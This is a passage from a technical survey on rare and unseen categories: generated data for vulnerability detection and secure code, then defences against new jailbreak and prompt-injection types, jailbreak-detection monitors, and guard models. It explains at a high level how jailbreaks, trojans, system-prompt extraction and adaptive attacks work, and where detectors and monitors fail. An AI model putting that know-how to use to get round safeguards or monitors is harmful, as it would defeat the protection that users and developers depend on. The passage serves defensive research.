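In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested focal loss and weight balancing on the task of naming the weakness that a security patch repairs. Weight balancing trains a model normally, then retrains its final classifier with class weights and limits on parameter size. The models were TreeVul, then the leading classifier for this task, and CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small, older code models. Zhou and colleagues sorted the test patches by how common their weakness type was and split them into a common half and a rare half.

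| Model | Common half | Rare half | Rare half, focal loss | Rare half, weight balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVul | 87.0% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| CodeBERT | 82.8% | 59.4% | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| CodeT5 | 81.6% | 50.7% | 53.4% | 54.5% |

The largest gain was 3.8 points, while the gaps between the halves ranged from 23 to 31 points. TreeVul's result with focal loss is doubtful because its published scores are identical to CodeBERT's ordinary scores. On two other tasks, recommending library calls and revising code after a review, focal loss lowered every score.

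According to the paper's abstract, models did up to 254% worse on rare labels, but a drop that large is impossible. The figure comes from code revision, where CodeBERT scored 17.7% on the common half and 5.0% on the rare half. The common score was 254% higher, so the rare score was 72% lower.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remedies did little because they treat all labels as unrelated. That assumption is reasonable for pictures of planes and carts, but many CWE types are closely related. The researchers propose pooling similar rare types to give the model more examples of each group. They also trained CodeBERT to predict whether a patch belonged to the rare half, and it was 81.7% accurate. A tool could use such a prediction to warn users that its answer may be unreliable.

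Wen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LIVABLE*, combined two losses and changed the balance between them during training:

Loss = T × focal loss + (1 − T) × label-smoothing loss

T = 1 − (current epoch / total epochs)²

Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the correct type slightly below 100%. In trials by Wen and colleagues, it helped more with common types, while focal loss helped more with rare ones. They assumed that common types are easier to learn and can be learned later, so they emphasized focal loss early in training. Over 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, the weight on focal loss falls to 96% at epoch 10, 75% at epoch 25 and zero at the end.

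Wen and colleagues tested this on vulnerable C and C++ functions from BigVul. On types with few examples, accuracy rose from 38.5% with cross-entropy to 53.8% with the combined loss. These percentages match five and seven correct answers out of 13. Focal loss alone and a form of class weighting also got seven, so the changing balance had no visible benefit for rare types. The combined loss did somewhat better on types of medium frequency, with 40 of 68 correct, compared with 35 for cross-entropy. The test didn't measure accuracy on individual types with fewer than 20 examples, because the researchers merged them all into one class.

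Weighting also can't make up for a lack of variety. If all ten LDAP examples use the same Java library, giving them more weight won't teach the model what the mistake looks like in Python.

### Simulated software projects

New examples could add variety to the rare categories. When Li, Bui and colleagues merged seven public datasets, they found 5,063 examples of improper input validation but only 39 of hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), where a programmer writes a password or key directly into the code. To fill such gaps, they generated examples with a group of language-model agents that simulate a small software project.

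The first agent receives a CWE number and description. It chooses a programming language, an application, its users and a way to attack it, keeping track of earlier choices to avoid repetition. A second agent writes a function that contains the weakness, with comments that explain the function's purpose but don't reveal the flaw. A third repairs the function, and a fourth checks that the weakness is present in the original and gone from the repair. For hard-coded credentials, the application might email appointment reminders for a clinic, with the mail server's password in the code. The repaired version would load the password from protected storage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the examples, and GPT-4o checked them.

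Li, Bui and colleagues used this method for testing and training. Their test set, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and their repairs for each of 21 types. They derived these types from MITRE's top 25 by resolving overlaps between entries. Only 190 of the 1,050 vulnerable functions come from real software. Seven researchers checked a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct.

They built a training set, TitanVul, from the seven merged datasets. They first removed about two-thirds of the original 304,726 pairs, which were duplicates or had identical "vulnerable" and "repaired" versions. For each remaining pair, one language-model agent judged whether the change fixed a vulnerability, a second criticized that verdict, and a third made the final decision. This left 38,548 pairs, none of which appear in BenchVul. In a manual check of 400 pairs, 94% were valid.

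### High scores on a dataset's own test

Li, Bui and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small code model, on TitanVul and on each of several other datasets. They tested each version on examples from its own dataset and on BenchVul. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Own dataset | BenchVul, real code | BenchVul, generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Vul | 96.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
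| BigVul | 70.3% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| TitanVul | 59.0% | 88.1% | 78.5% |
| CleanVul | 56.9% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| CVEfixes | 51.8% | 83.7% | 70.2% |

The models trained on Real-Vul and BigVul did best on their own datasets but no better than chance on BenchVul's real code. Real-Vul pairs vulnerable functions with unrelated safe functions from the same projects, so a model can succeed by recognizing the kind of code that tends to have vulnerabilities, such as code that handles memory. On BenchVul, the model has to tell a vulnerable function from the repaired version of the same function. Earlier researchers found that only 25% of BigVul's examples were valid vulnerability fixes. The BigVul model was close to chance on almost every weakness type, not just on average.

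BenchVul is probably an easy test for a model with suitable training. The TitanVul model did far better on it than on TitanVul's own test examples. BenchVul includes only flaws visible within a single function, and 149 of its 190 real examples are SQL injection, operating-system command injection or cross-site scripting. The TitanVul model scored 78.2% on C and C++ code alone, almost the same as the CleanVul model's 78.1%.

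Li, Bui and colleagues then added 100 generated pairs per weakness type to TitanVul. Accuracy rose from 88.1% to 93.2% on BenchVul's real code and from 78.5% to 88.8% on its generated code. For hard-coded credentials, it rose from 58.7% to 86.3%, one of the largest gains for any type.

That gain is less convincing than it looks. The 190 real examples cover only seven types, and hard-coded credentials isn't one of them, so the same process produced both the extra training examples and all the test items for this type. The model may have learned how Claude typically repairs this weakness, which would help less with repairs by human programmers. The gain on real code doesn't have this problem, but it comes mostly from three common types.

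Every type received new examples at once, so the experiment also can't show how much of the effect on a type came from its own examples and how much transferred from the others. Leaving the generated examples of hard-coded credentials out of training and then testing the model on that type, ideally in real code, would separate the two.

### Generating examples from the CWE list

Training data for models that write code has the same shortage. SafeCoder's search of GitHub found 71 examples of cross-site scripting but only one of CWE-732, which covers wrong permissions on important files and other resources. Two later methods start from the list of weaknesses, so they can produce examples of types almost absent from public patches.

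*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses programming tasks designed to provoke mistakes in the model being trained. Only about 0.7% of the ordinary tasks in a standard dataset led to vulnerable code, so Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrite ordinary tasks to make a particular weakness likely. One task was to write a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a text. The rewritten task was to build a web application that displays this character alongside the user's original text, which creates an opportunity for cross-site scripting.

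The model under training attempts the task several times, and a static analyzer flags the vulnerable programs. The same model then repairs them with the analyzer's findings in its prompt. Training raises the probability of the repaired program relative to the vulnerable one. To stop the model from applying the repairs everywhere, further examples train it to prefer ordinary code for the original task. Without them, it might start escaping text that a program only prints to the command line.

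After this training on ProSec's data, the analyzer flagged 26.0% of CodeLlama-7B's programs, down from 52.0%, compared with 40.3% after the same kind of training on SafeCoder's data. ProSec's dataset is about seven times larger, but size explains only part of its advantage. In a smaller test, the analyzer flagged 40.8% of a model's programs before training, 33.1% after training on SafeCoder's data, 28.9% after training on a ProSec sample of the same size, and 25.0% after training on the full ProSec dataset.

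In *Secure-Instruct*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description and a code example from MITRE's catalogue entry for each of 44 weakness types and asked for deliberately vulnerable programs. They kept a program only if two static analyzers agreed on the weakness, then had the models repair it and rechecked the result. Only 475 of the 1,560 programs passed the first check. The final 856 pairs covered 25 of the 44 types, leaving 19 with none.

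To include those types, Li, Rabbi and colleagues also requested secure programs directly and kept 15,600 that passed both analyzers. Analyzers miss weaknesses that their rules don't cover, so the secure programs may be least reliable for the types with no confirmed vulnerable programs.

On a test of 93 scenarios, Secure-Instruct increased the share of secure programs by an average of 28.5% over the original models and did 12.6% better than SafeCoder. The test shares no examples with the training data, but both cover 44 types, apparently the same ones. The main ProSec experiments don't hold out any types either, so neither result is evidence of transfer to an unseen type.

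The two methods may suit different rare weaknesses. ProSec trains on mistakes the model makes, whereas a flaw that Claude plants may not resemble an accidental one. But ProSec depends on the model repairing its own code. If the model can't correctly escape text for an LDAP query, it may produce no usable repair and so no training pair. In Secure-Instruct, a stronger model can supply the missing knowledge.

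### Repetition, generator habits and unlisted categories

Repeated examples are easy to memorize. A model trained on the same ten LDAP functions 99 times each can reach a very low training loss by learning their variable names. Developers can detect this by testing on LDAP code from other projects.

Generated examples differ from one another, but they may share patterns that come from the generator. *Addressing the C/C++ Vulnerability Datasets Limitation* notes that artificial collections such as Juliet often lack the complexity and variability of real vulnerabilities. Language models can write more varied code than the templates used for older collections, but Xu and colleagues still found their generated tasks too similar. They produced 10,000 tasks per weakness, grouped them by similarity and kept the 2,000 most diverse. This removes near copies but can't add situations that the generator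 never produces. If a generator always stores its hard-coded password in a variable called `password`, a detector could learn to search for that name. Testing the detector on code from a different generator would reveal some of these shortcuts, though testing it on real code would reveal more.

None of these methods can help with a category that nobody has listed. Copying needs at least one example, the class-weight formula divides by zero when n_c is zero, a generator needs a description, and an analyzer needs a rule. Until somebody describes a new weakness, developers have to rely on transfer from the categories they already know. After that, synthesis can shorten the time during which models have no examples of it. Xu and colleagues spent about $5 generating the tasks for one weakness, and defenders against jailbreaks similarly generate variants of a newly discovered attack.

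## Defending against unseen types of jailbreak

A low average failure rate is less reassuring for jailbreaks than for insecure code. Programmers usually try to avoid weaknesses, but attackers can keep using any type of jailbreak that works, however rare it was in the training data.

Developers can train the model to resist attacks or add a detector that screens prompts before the model answers. Researchers usually report either the share of attacks that get a harmful answer (the attack success rate) or the share that the model rejects. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures, so researchers also need to count refusals of harmless requests. Some of these tests use ordinary requests, while others use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

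### Perturbing the model's internal states

In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to respond correctly to them, which works only for failures they can find. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's internal activations, so developers don't need an input that triggers the failure. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tests whether this method protects against kinds of attack absent from training.

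A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose f is the first few layers and g is the rest. For an input x with the correct output y, ordinary adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of Loss(g(f(x + δ)), y)

while latent adversarial training solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and δ is a perturbation with a fixed size limit. The inner step finds the perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. The only difference is where δ enters. Later layers represent the input more abstractly, so many different attacks might push the model into similar internal states. Training on those states could protect against attacks that nobody has found.

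The best evidence comes from image classification. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier with each method and tested it on 18 kinds of attack that weren't used in training. Latent adversarial training gave a better trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy on attacked ones. By their measure, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. At most of the points they checked, ordinary adversarial training left the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks than before.

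The results for language were weaker. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, the advantage on unseen human-written attacks was only 1.1%. The researchers also planted trojans, hidden behaviors activated by a trigger phrase, in Llama-2-7B and tried to remove them without using the triggers. Latent adversarial training worked better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. In some settings, both methods made the trojans stronger, as did training with random perturbations.

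Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They measured how much this training lowered performance on normal data, so we can't tell from their results how many harmless requests a chat model would refuse after it. How well the method works also depends heavily on which layer the developers perturb.

### New attacks as combinations of old skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (ICLR 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old tricks, which it calls skills. If so, developers could prepare models for future attacks by training them on combinations of known skills.

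The researchers used an automated pipeline to extract skills from 32 attack papers published over two years. They then compressed the skills into a smaller "dictionary" of basic skills, or primitives. Dictionary learning represents each item as a list of numbers and approximates it with a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries. A typical version minimizes

‖X − DA‖² + λ Σ|a|

where X contains the extracted skills, D the dictionary entries and A the weights a. The first term penalizes poor approximations. The second pushes most weights to zero, so that each skill uses only a few entries. A language model then describes each entry in words.

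Combinations of earlier skills accounted for much of the content of later attacks, and the fit improved as the dictionary covered more earlier skills. Training models on prompts that combined several of these skills made them considerably more resistant to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, and reportedly kept refusals of harmless requests low. Covering more skills mattered more than adding data.

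The training results are better evidence than the dictionary's fit, because a dictionary that is general enough could describe almost any attack in hindsight without helping to stop it. Academic papers also build on one another, so published attacks may reuse old skills more than attacks from elsewhere do. If a future attack depended on a new skill, the dictionary wouldn't contain it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, there are a lot of combinations to cover. Fifty primitives make 19,600 sets of three. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses the same idea to test models. It combines attack primitives from papers, public code and online communities, plus a few of its own, into a very large set of attacks.

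### Training on plain harmful requests

A developer might not need examples of jailbreaks at all. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared training on several kinds of attack with training on plain harmful requests, which ask for something dangerous without trying to get around the model's safeguards.

AttentionSwitch leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and adjusts some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from other parts of the text. It selects 20% of the heads and multiplies the output of each by

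α = exp[λ tanh(q · w / √d + b)]

where q is the head's query (the normalized list of numbers it uses to look for relevant text), d is the length of that list, and w and b are learned. With λ set to log 5, α lies between 1/5 and 5, so training can turn a head down or up by as much as a factor of five. The method learns which heads to adjust and how much to adjust them at the same time.

The main version used just 30 training prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The harmful ones were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five computer-optimized jailbreaks. Other versions used 15 harmful prompts of a single kind. Obidov and colleagues tested each version with five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on nine kinds of harmful prompt, including plain requests. The table shows the averages.

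| Harmful training examples | Harmful prompts rejected | Ordinary requests answered | Harmless but alarming requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Computer-optimized jailbreaks only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

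Training on plain requests alone produced 96.44% rejection, compared with 96.58% for training on all three kinds of prompt. Plain requests alone therefore retained about 99% of the gain, or (96.44 − 71.21) / (96.58 − 71.21). The average includes the kinds of prompt used in training, but the result is similar without them. On the six kinds that neither version saw, the plain-request version rejected 96.4% and the three-kind version rejected 97.2%. Five of those six are computer-optimized attacks, and only the three-kind version had trained on a closely related attack.

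The plain-request version even rejected more human-written jailbreaks (94.4%) than the version trained on five of them (88.7%). With so few training examples, the particular prompts may matter more than their type.

These results suggest that much of the protection doesn't require attack examples. A jailbreak still contains a harmful request, and the original models already refused about 90% of such requests when they were asked plainly. The training taught each model to give refusals like those it already produced, so it probably made an existing behavior more reliable, much as SecPI seems to have drawn on what models already knew about secure code. A model without earlier safety training might gain far less.

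Attack examples were still useful, however. Training on human-written jailbreaks cut failures from 3.6% to 1.7% compared with training on plain requests. Failures fell further on prompts that another model had rewritten, from 6.2% to 1.5%. But the share of ordinary requests that got no helpful answer doubled from 1.5% to 3.0%.

A model can also score a high rejection rate by refusing most requests, harmful or not. After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the 30 mixed prompts, the model rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts, almost the same as with AttentionSwitch, but answered only 24.6% of ordinary requests.

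### A mechanism that different jailbreaks share

Training on a single kind of prompt can help against many attacks, perhaps partly because the attacks affect the model in similar ways. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) looked for a shared mechanism in seven chat models, using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests.

For each type that worked, they recorded the model's internal activations at the end of a request, with and without the jailbreak. The average difference is the "jailbreak vector":

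v = (1/N) Σ (activations with the jailbreak − activations without it)

where N is the number of requests. They then subtracted this vector while the model processed jailbreaks of the same and other types. All the test prompts had previously succeeded, so the success rate without any change was 100%. The table shows the rates afterwards for the four models that were easiest to jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector |
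|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all jailbreaks of other types, even when the prompts had little in common. Part of the effect is simple disruption, since random vectors also stopped at least about a third of the attacks. But the jailbreak vectors stopped many more and usually produced a clear refusal.

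Ball and colleagues also compared the activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that represents harmfulness. Successful jailbreaks generally moved the activations away from this direction, as if the request had become less harmful. Removing the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective in three of the four models, but had little effect in MPT 7B. The jailbreak types that reduced apparent harmfulness most also weren't always the most successful. Reducing apparent harmfulness therefore seems to be a common mechanism, but not the only one.

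*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) supports the same conclusion for models that also take images. Jailbreak directions from different datasets gave similar protection, with attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points of each other. This is weaker evidence about unseen attack types, because the datasets may differ more in the subjects of their requests than in their methods of attack.

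A shared mechanism doesn't guarantee a usable defense. Subtracting the vectors reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by up to 16 points for Qwen and up to 5 for the Llama models. Ball and colleagues didn't use this test to count refusals of harmless requests, so the harm to ordinary users could be larger or smaller. They also left out attacks that rely on a long series of examples or messages, which may work differently.

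### Generating variants of a new attack

Developers can also wait for a new attack to appear and then respond quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how much protection a few observed jailbreaks could provide. For each of six attack strategies, a language model used an observed example to write up to 1,000 similar prompts about other harmful requests. The researchers trained a guard model on these prompts and harmless ones.

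With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies. It fell more than 15-fold on modified versions of the strategies that were missing from the training data. Most of this reduction depended on the generated prompts. Across both tests, the success rate averaged about 12% when the guard model trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated variants.

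Filters that search for particular text patterns worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the modified ones than the guard model did. This is probably because the guard model relied less on exact wording.

Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard model's threshold to keep its refusal rate about the same as before. On real, harmless ChatGPT prompts, refusals rose only slightly. They may rise more on harmless prompts from other sources, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts.

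The 15-fold reduction applies to variants of known strategies. Peng and colleagues didn't leave out a whole strategy, so the result doesn't show how the guard model would handle an unrelated one. Rapid response also allows some attacks to succeed before developers notice them. That may be acceptable if each success does little harm, but not if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

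### Leaving out whole types of attack

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a small text classifier, BERT, to tell jailbreaks from genuine prompts, leaving out one of five jailbreak types at a time. When all five types were in the training data, the classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. When one type was left out, the result depended on which types remained.

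The largest drop was for appeals to ethics, which try to give the model a moral reason to break its rules. The classifier missed 8% of these, and they had little in common with the other types in the data. Three of the held-out types were closely related, since in each the prompt claims that the model has special privileges. When one of these was held out, the other two stayed in the training data. The classifier caught every example of two of these types and missed 4% of the third. It also missed 4% of role-play jailbreaks, although leaving out this type removed the most training data.

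This pattern fits the results for software weaknesses, where the strongest transfer was from out-of-bounds writes to out-of-bounds reads. But the exact figures are uncertain. People labeled only ten ethical appeals by hand, and a set of classifiers with just over 80% accuracy labeled the rest of the data. Some ethical appeals could therefore have stayed in the training set under another label, and a single prompt can also combine several types.

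Overall accuracy was about 99% or higher in each test, so the classifier flagged at most about 1.5% of harmless prompts. However, many jailbreaks in the data came from the same online communities and shared words such as "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI". The classifier may have relied partly on these words, which new jailbreaks from elsewhere might not contain.

Detectors can do even better on unseen types of attack when all the attacks have the same goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to make a model reveal the hidden instructions its developer gave it. When one family of attacks was left out of training, the detector still caught an average of 99.98% of that family's attacks, and it flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. The shared goal probably made the unseen families easier to recognize, whereas a jailbreak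 detector has to cover requests on any dangerous subject.

### Detecting that an attack is new

It would help to know when an attack doesn't resemble anything in the training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) approaches this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares new cases with a set of known ones. The paper defines a source as one attack method used against one model.

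The method first measures how far a prompt's internal representation is from the typical prompt of a known source. It then compares this distance with those of n "calibration" prompts from that source:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If four of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new prompt, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p means the new prompt would be unusual for that source.

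If the prompt comes from the source, conformal methods guarantee that the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of distances. This guarantee requires the new prompt and the calibration prompts to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent prompts from one unchanging source meet this condition.

A detector's calibration guarantee doesn't extend to jailbreaks from a new source, because they may differ systematically from the calibration prompts. Suppose a developer uses known jailbreaks to set a threshold that catches 95% of them. The guarantee covers further jailbreaks from the same sources. On a new source, the detector might catch 99% or none, and the developer can't tell which from the calibration data.

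Qian and colleagues use this failure as a signal. Their monitor, Persist-3, averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known source. A high average means a poor fit. The monitor raises an alarm if even the best-fitting source's average is above a threshold three times in a row. This avoids alarms when an attacker merely switches between known sources, although the mix of prompts from both sources can still cause one shortly after the switch.

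The false-alarm guarantee doesn't mean that the monitor will notice a new source. For that, Qian and colleagues prove a separate lower bound:

Probability of detection ≥ 1 − L K exp(−2WΔ² / b²)

L is the number of consecutive crossings needed, K is the number of known sources, and W is the number of prompts in each average. The margin Δ is how far the new source's expected average exceeds the threshold for the known source it most resembles, and b is the largest possible value of −log p. With L = 3, K = 10, W = 10 and 99 calibration prompts per source, a margin of 3 guarantees a detection probability above 99%. The guaranteed probability is only about 31% with a margin of 2, and there is no guarantee with a margin of 1.

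The researchers held out each of 11 attack methods in turn. Persist-3 detected the switch to an unseen source in 45.8% of cases, and a second monitor that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected it in 64.8%. Most misses came from new sources that closely resembled a known one. Across the methods, the correlation between the estimated margin and the detection rate was 0.98.

Existing defenses often failed to stop the new attack, so its resemblance to a known source could still matter. In another test, Qian and colleagues added the monitors to two existing detectors. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one of them, MTK, which compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with those of harmless and openly malicious prompts and needs no jailbreak examples. MTK alone blocked 39.7% of the attacks that had originally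 worked. Adding Persist-3 raised this to 47.1%, and adding the other monitor raised it to 49.7%, assuming that a stricter review would stop every prompt the monitor sent to it.

Neither monitor raised an alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known source. But these streams contained attacks, so the result doesn't show how often harmless requests would be refused. In real use, harmless prompts would have to be filtered out first, or the monitor might raise an alarm when users' interests change. A false alarm could cause many unnecessary reviews, because the system then sends every later prompt in that stream for review. The proofs also assume that prompts arrive independently between switches, which isn't true when an attacker revises each prompt after seeing the last answer.

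### Detection at realistic thresholds

Most detectors give each prompt a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A deployed detector must raise few false alarms, so its threshold has to be high enough that few harmless prompts exceed it. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss most attacks at that threshold.

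In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors, including MTK, that use a model's internal signals. The tests covered four chat models and 12 families of attack. They set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated dataset. At the same thresholds, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model.

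Resetting the thresholds with real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the detectors then missed more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. When false alarms were limited to 1%, no combination of internal detector and chat model caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had an AUROC of 0.962 on Llama-3 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at this limit.

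Even the 1% limit would allow many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks. A detector that catches 41.6% of jailbreaks and flags 1% of harmless prompts would stop about 42 jailbreaks and 999 harmless prompts, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct.

The averages also hide large differences between families. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The prompts in that family had similar scores, so a small change in the threshold moved almost all of them across it. A test at a single threshold could make the detector look ineffective or perfect against that family, depending on the threshold chosen.

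Tehabsim and colleagues then took the 1,600 prompts that MTK uses for comparison and replaced 200 of the malicious ones with examples of this family. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts instead. They reset the threshold each time to allow 5% false alarms.

| Chat model | Target family, control | Target family, examples added | Other families, control | Other families, examples added |
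|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On three of the four models, the examples greatly improved detection of their own jailbreak family, but on two of those three, detection of the other families fell by six or seven points. On Mistral, the fourth model, the examples didn't improve detection of their own family, and detection of the others collapsed. So a developer who adds a newly discovered attack to a detector's data should retest the detector on the old attacks.

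These results don't necessarily contradict the evidence for a shared mechanism, because a mechanism can be common to most jailbreaks and still be hard to detect without also flagging harmless prompts. If successful jailbreaks make a request look less harmful inside the model, a detector that measures harmfulness there will get a weaker signal. The two studies also used mostly different attacks. Ball and colleagues selected only jailbreaks that had worked, whereas Tehabsim and colleagues counted attack prompts whether or not they produced a harmful answer.

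### Attackers who adapt

All the held-out tests so far use attacks that researchers chose in advance. An attacker can instead try different methods and keep whichever works best. Benchmarks usually report the average success rate across attacks, but such an attacker's success rate is closer to the maximum. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models. Against one open-weight model, the attacks succeeded 9.13% of the time on average and half of them never worked, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

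Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Attempts against a real model aren't fully independent, but an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than this.

*AttentionSwitch* tested its defense against two kinds of automated attack, with and without letting them adapt to the defended model. The version trained only on plain requests failed on 5.3% of prompts when the attacks could not adapt and 14.8% when they could. It still failed less often than the undefended models, which failed on about 41%. Training without attack examples therefore gave protection against adaptive attacks, but the ordinary test understated the failure rate under those attacks by a factor of almost three.

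*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Averaged across defenses on a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defense had a 21.7% success rate, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The adaptive test used 40 cases selected for vulnerability and the fixed test used 420, so the choice of cases may account for part of the difference. The paper also finds that adversarial training remains brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies, which agrees with the emphasis on skill coverage in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*.

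*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defense tested only on a fixed set of attacks should not be called robust. The argument also applies to tests on held-out types of jailbreak. Leaving a type out of training shows whether the training transfers to attacks designed without the new defense in mind. But it overestimates how well the defense will hold against a determined attacker, who will look for the types to which training transferred least.

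Fixed tests are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and a defense that fails them will also fail against an attacker who adapts. *AI Security Leaderboard* treats resistance to fixed attacks as a minimum standard. It notes that adaptive methods can work better against the most robust models but require far more resources, because each one has to search for successful attacks on the live system.

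Developers can also combine defenses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found no single defense that was best against every attack, and tests combinations at different stages of processing. Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and the model behind it fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get through both, but if both fail on the same attacks, 10% still get through. Such overlap is more likely when the defenses share a mechanism, and an adaptive attacker will search for prompts that beat both. Developers should therefore test a combination against attacks aimed at the whole system. The same test should include harmless requests from real users, because each added layer can also refuse some of these requests.

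## Classifying harmful content of unseen types

Jailbreak types describe how a user asks for something harmful. Guard models also have to classify what the user is asking for, which developers usually sort into subjects such as self-harm, fraud and copyright violation. Every platform has its own rules and new kinds of harm keep appearing, so a guard model will eventually receive requests on subjects missing from its training data.

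When a guard model is given harmful content of a type missing from its training data, it may have to do one of two things. The simpler task is to recognize that the content is unsafe. Suppose the training data contained nothing about fraud, and a user asks for a letter that will trick pensioners into giving away their bank details. The guard model succeeds if it flags the request, even if it can't identify the type of harm. The other task is to apply a newly written rule. A bank that teaches its staff to spot scams might allow sample scam letters but ban any that contain a working payment link. A guard model that flags every scam letter would fail at this task because it would also block the samples the bank allows.

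### Classifiers with a fixed list of categories

To train an ordinary safety classifier, developers write a policy, people label thousands of examples according to it, and training adjusts the classifier until it reproduces the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the policy itself is never part of the classifier's input. The classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones.

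Some of these classifiers only label content as safe or unsafe, and others also pick a category from a fixed list. Either kind may flag content on an unseen subject, though a classifier with a list can only assign it to a neighboring category or "other". Neither can apply a new rule without new labels and more training.

How well these classifiers work depends on the kind of text. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models in eight domains. The Granite Guardian models did well on formal material from human resources, finance and education, while LLM Guard did best on social media. Newer models in a series handled a wider range of risks than older ones but didn't always improve on common risks.

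### Removing topics from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested the first task directly. Their classifier, LEG, labels a prompt as safe or unsafe and marks the words that led to the label. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts unsafe prompts by topic. They then chose four topics at random, deleted every training example on them, and retrained the model. The table shows the F1 scores of the version with 86 million parameters.

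| Topic | All topics in training | Four topics removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Scores on three of the four topics hardly changed, but the copyright score fell by 25 points. Only unsafe prompts have a topic in WildGuardMix, so each topic's score probably includes no safe prompts and therefore no false alarms. If so, the copyright scores match 24 correct answers out of 31 with full training and 14 without the topic. By the same reasoning, the number of correct answers on each of the other topics changed by about one at most.

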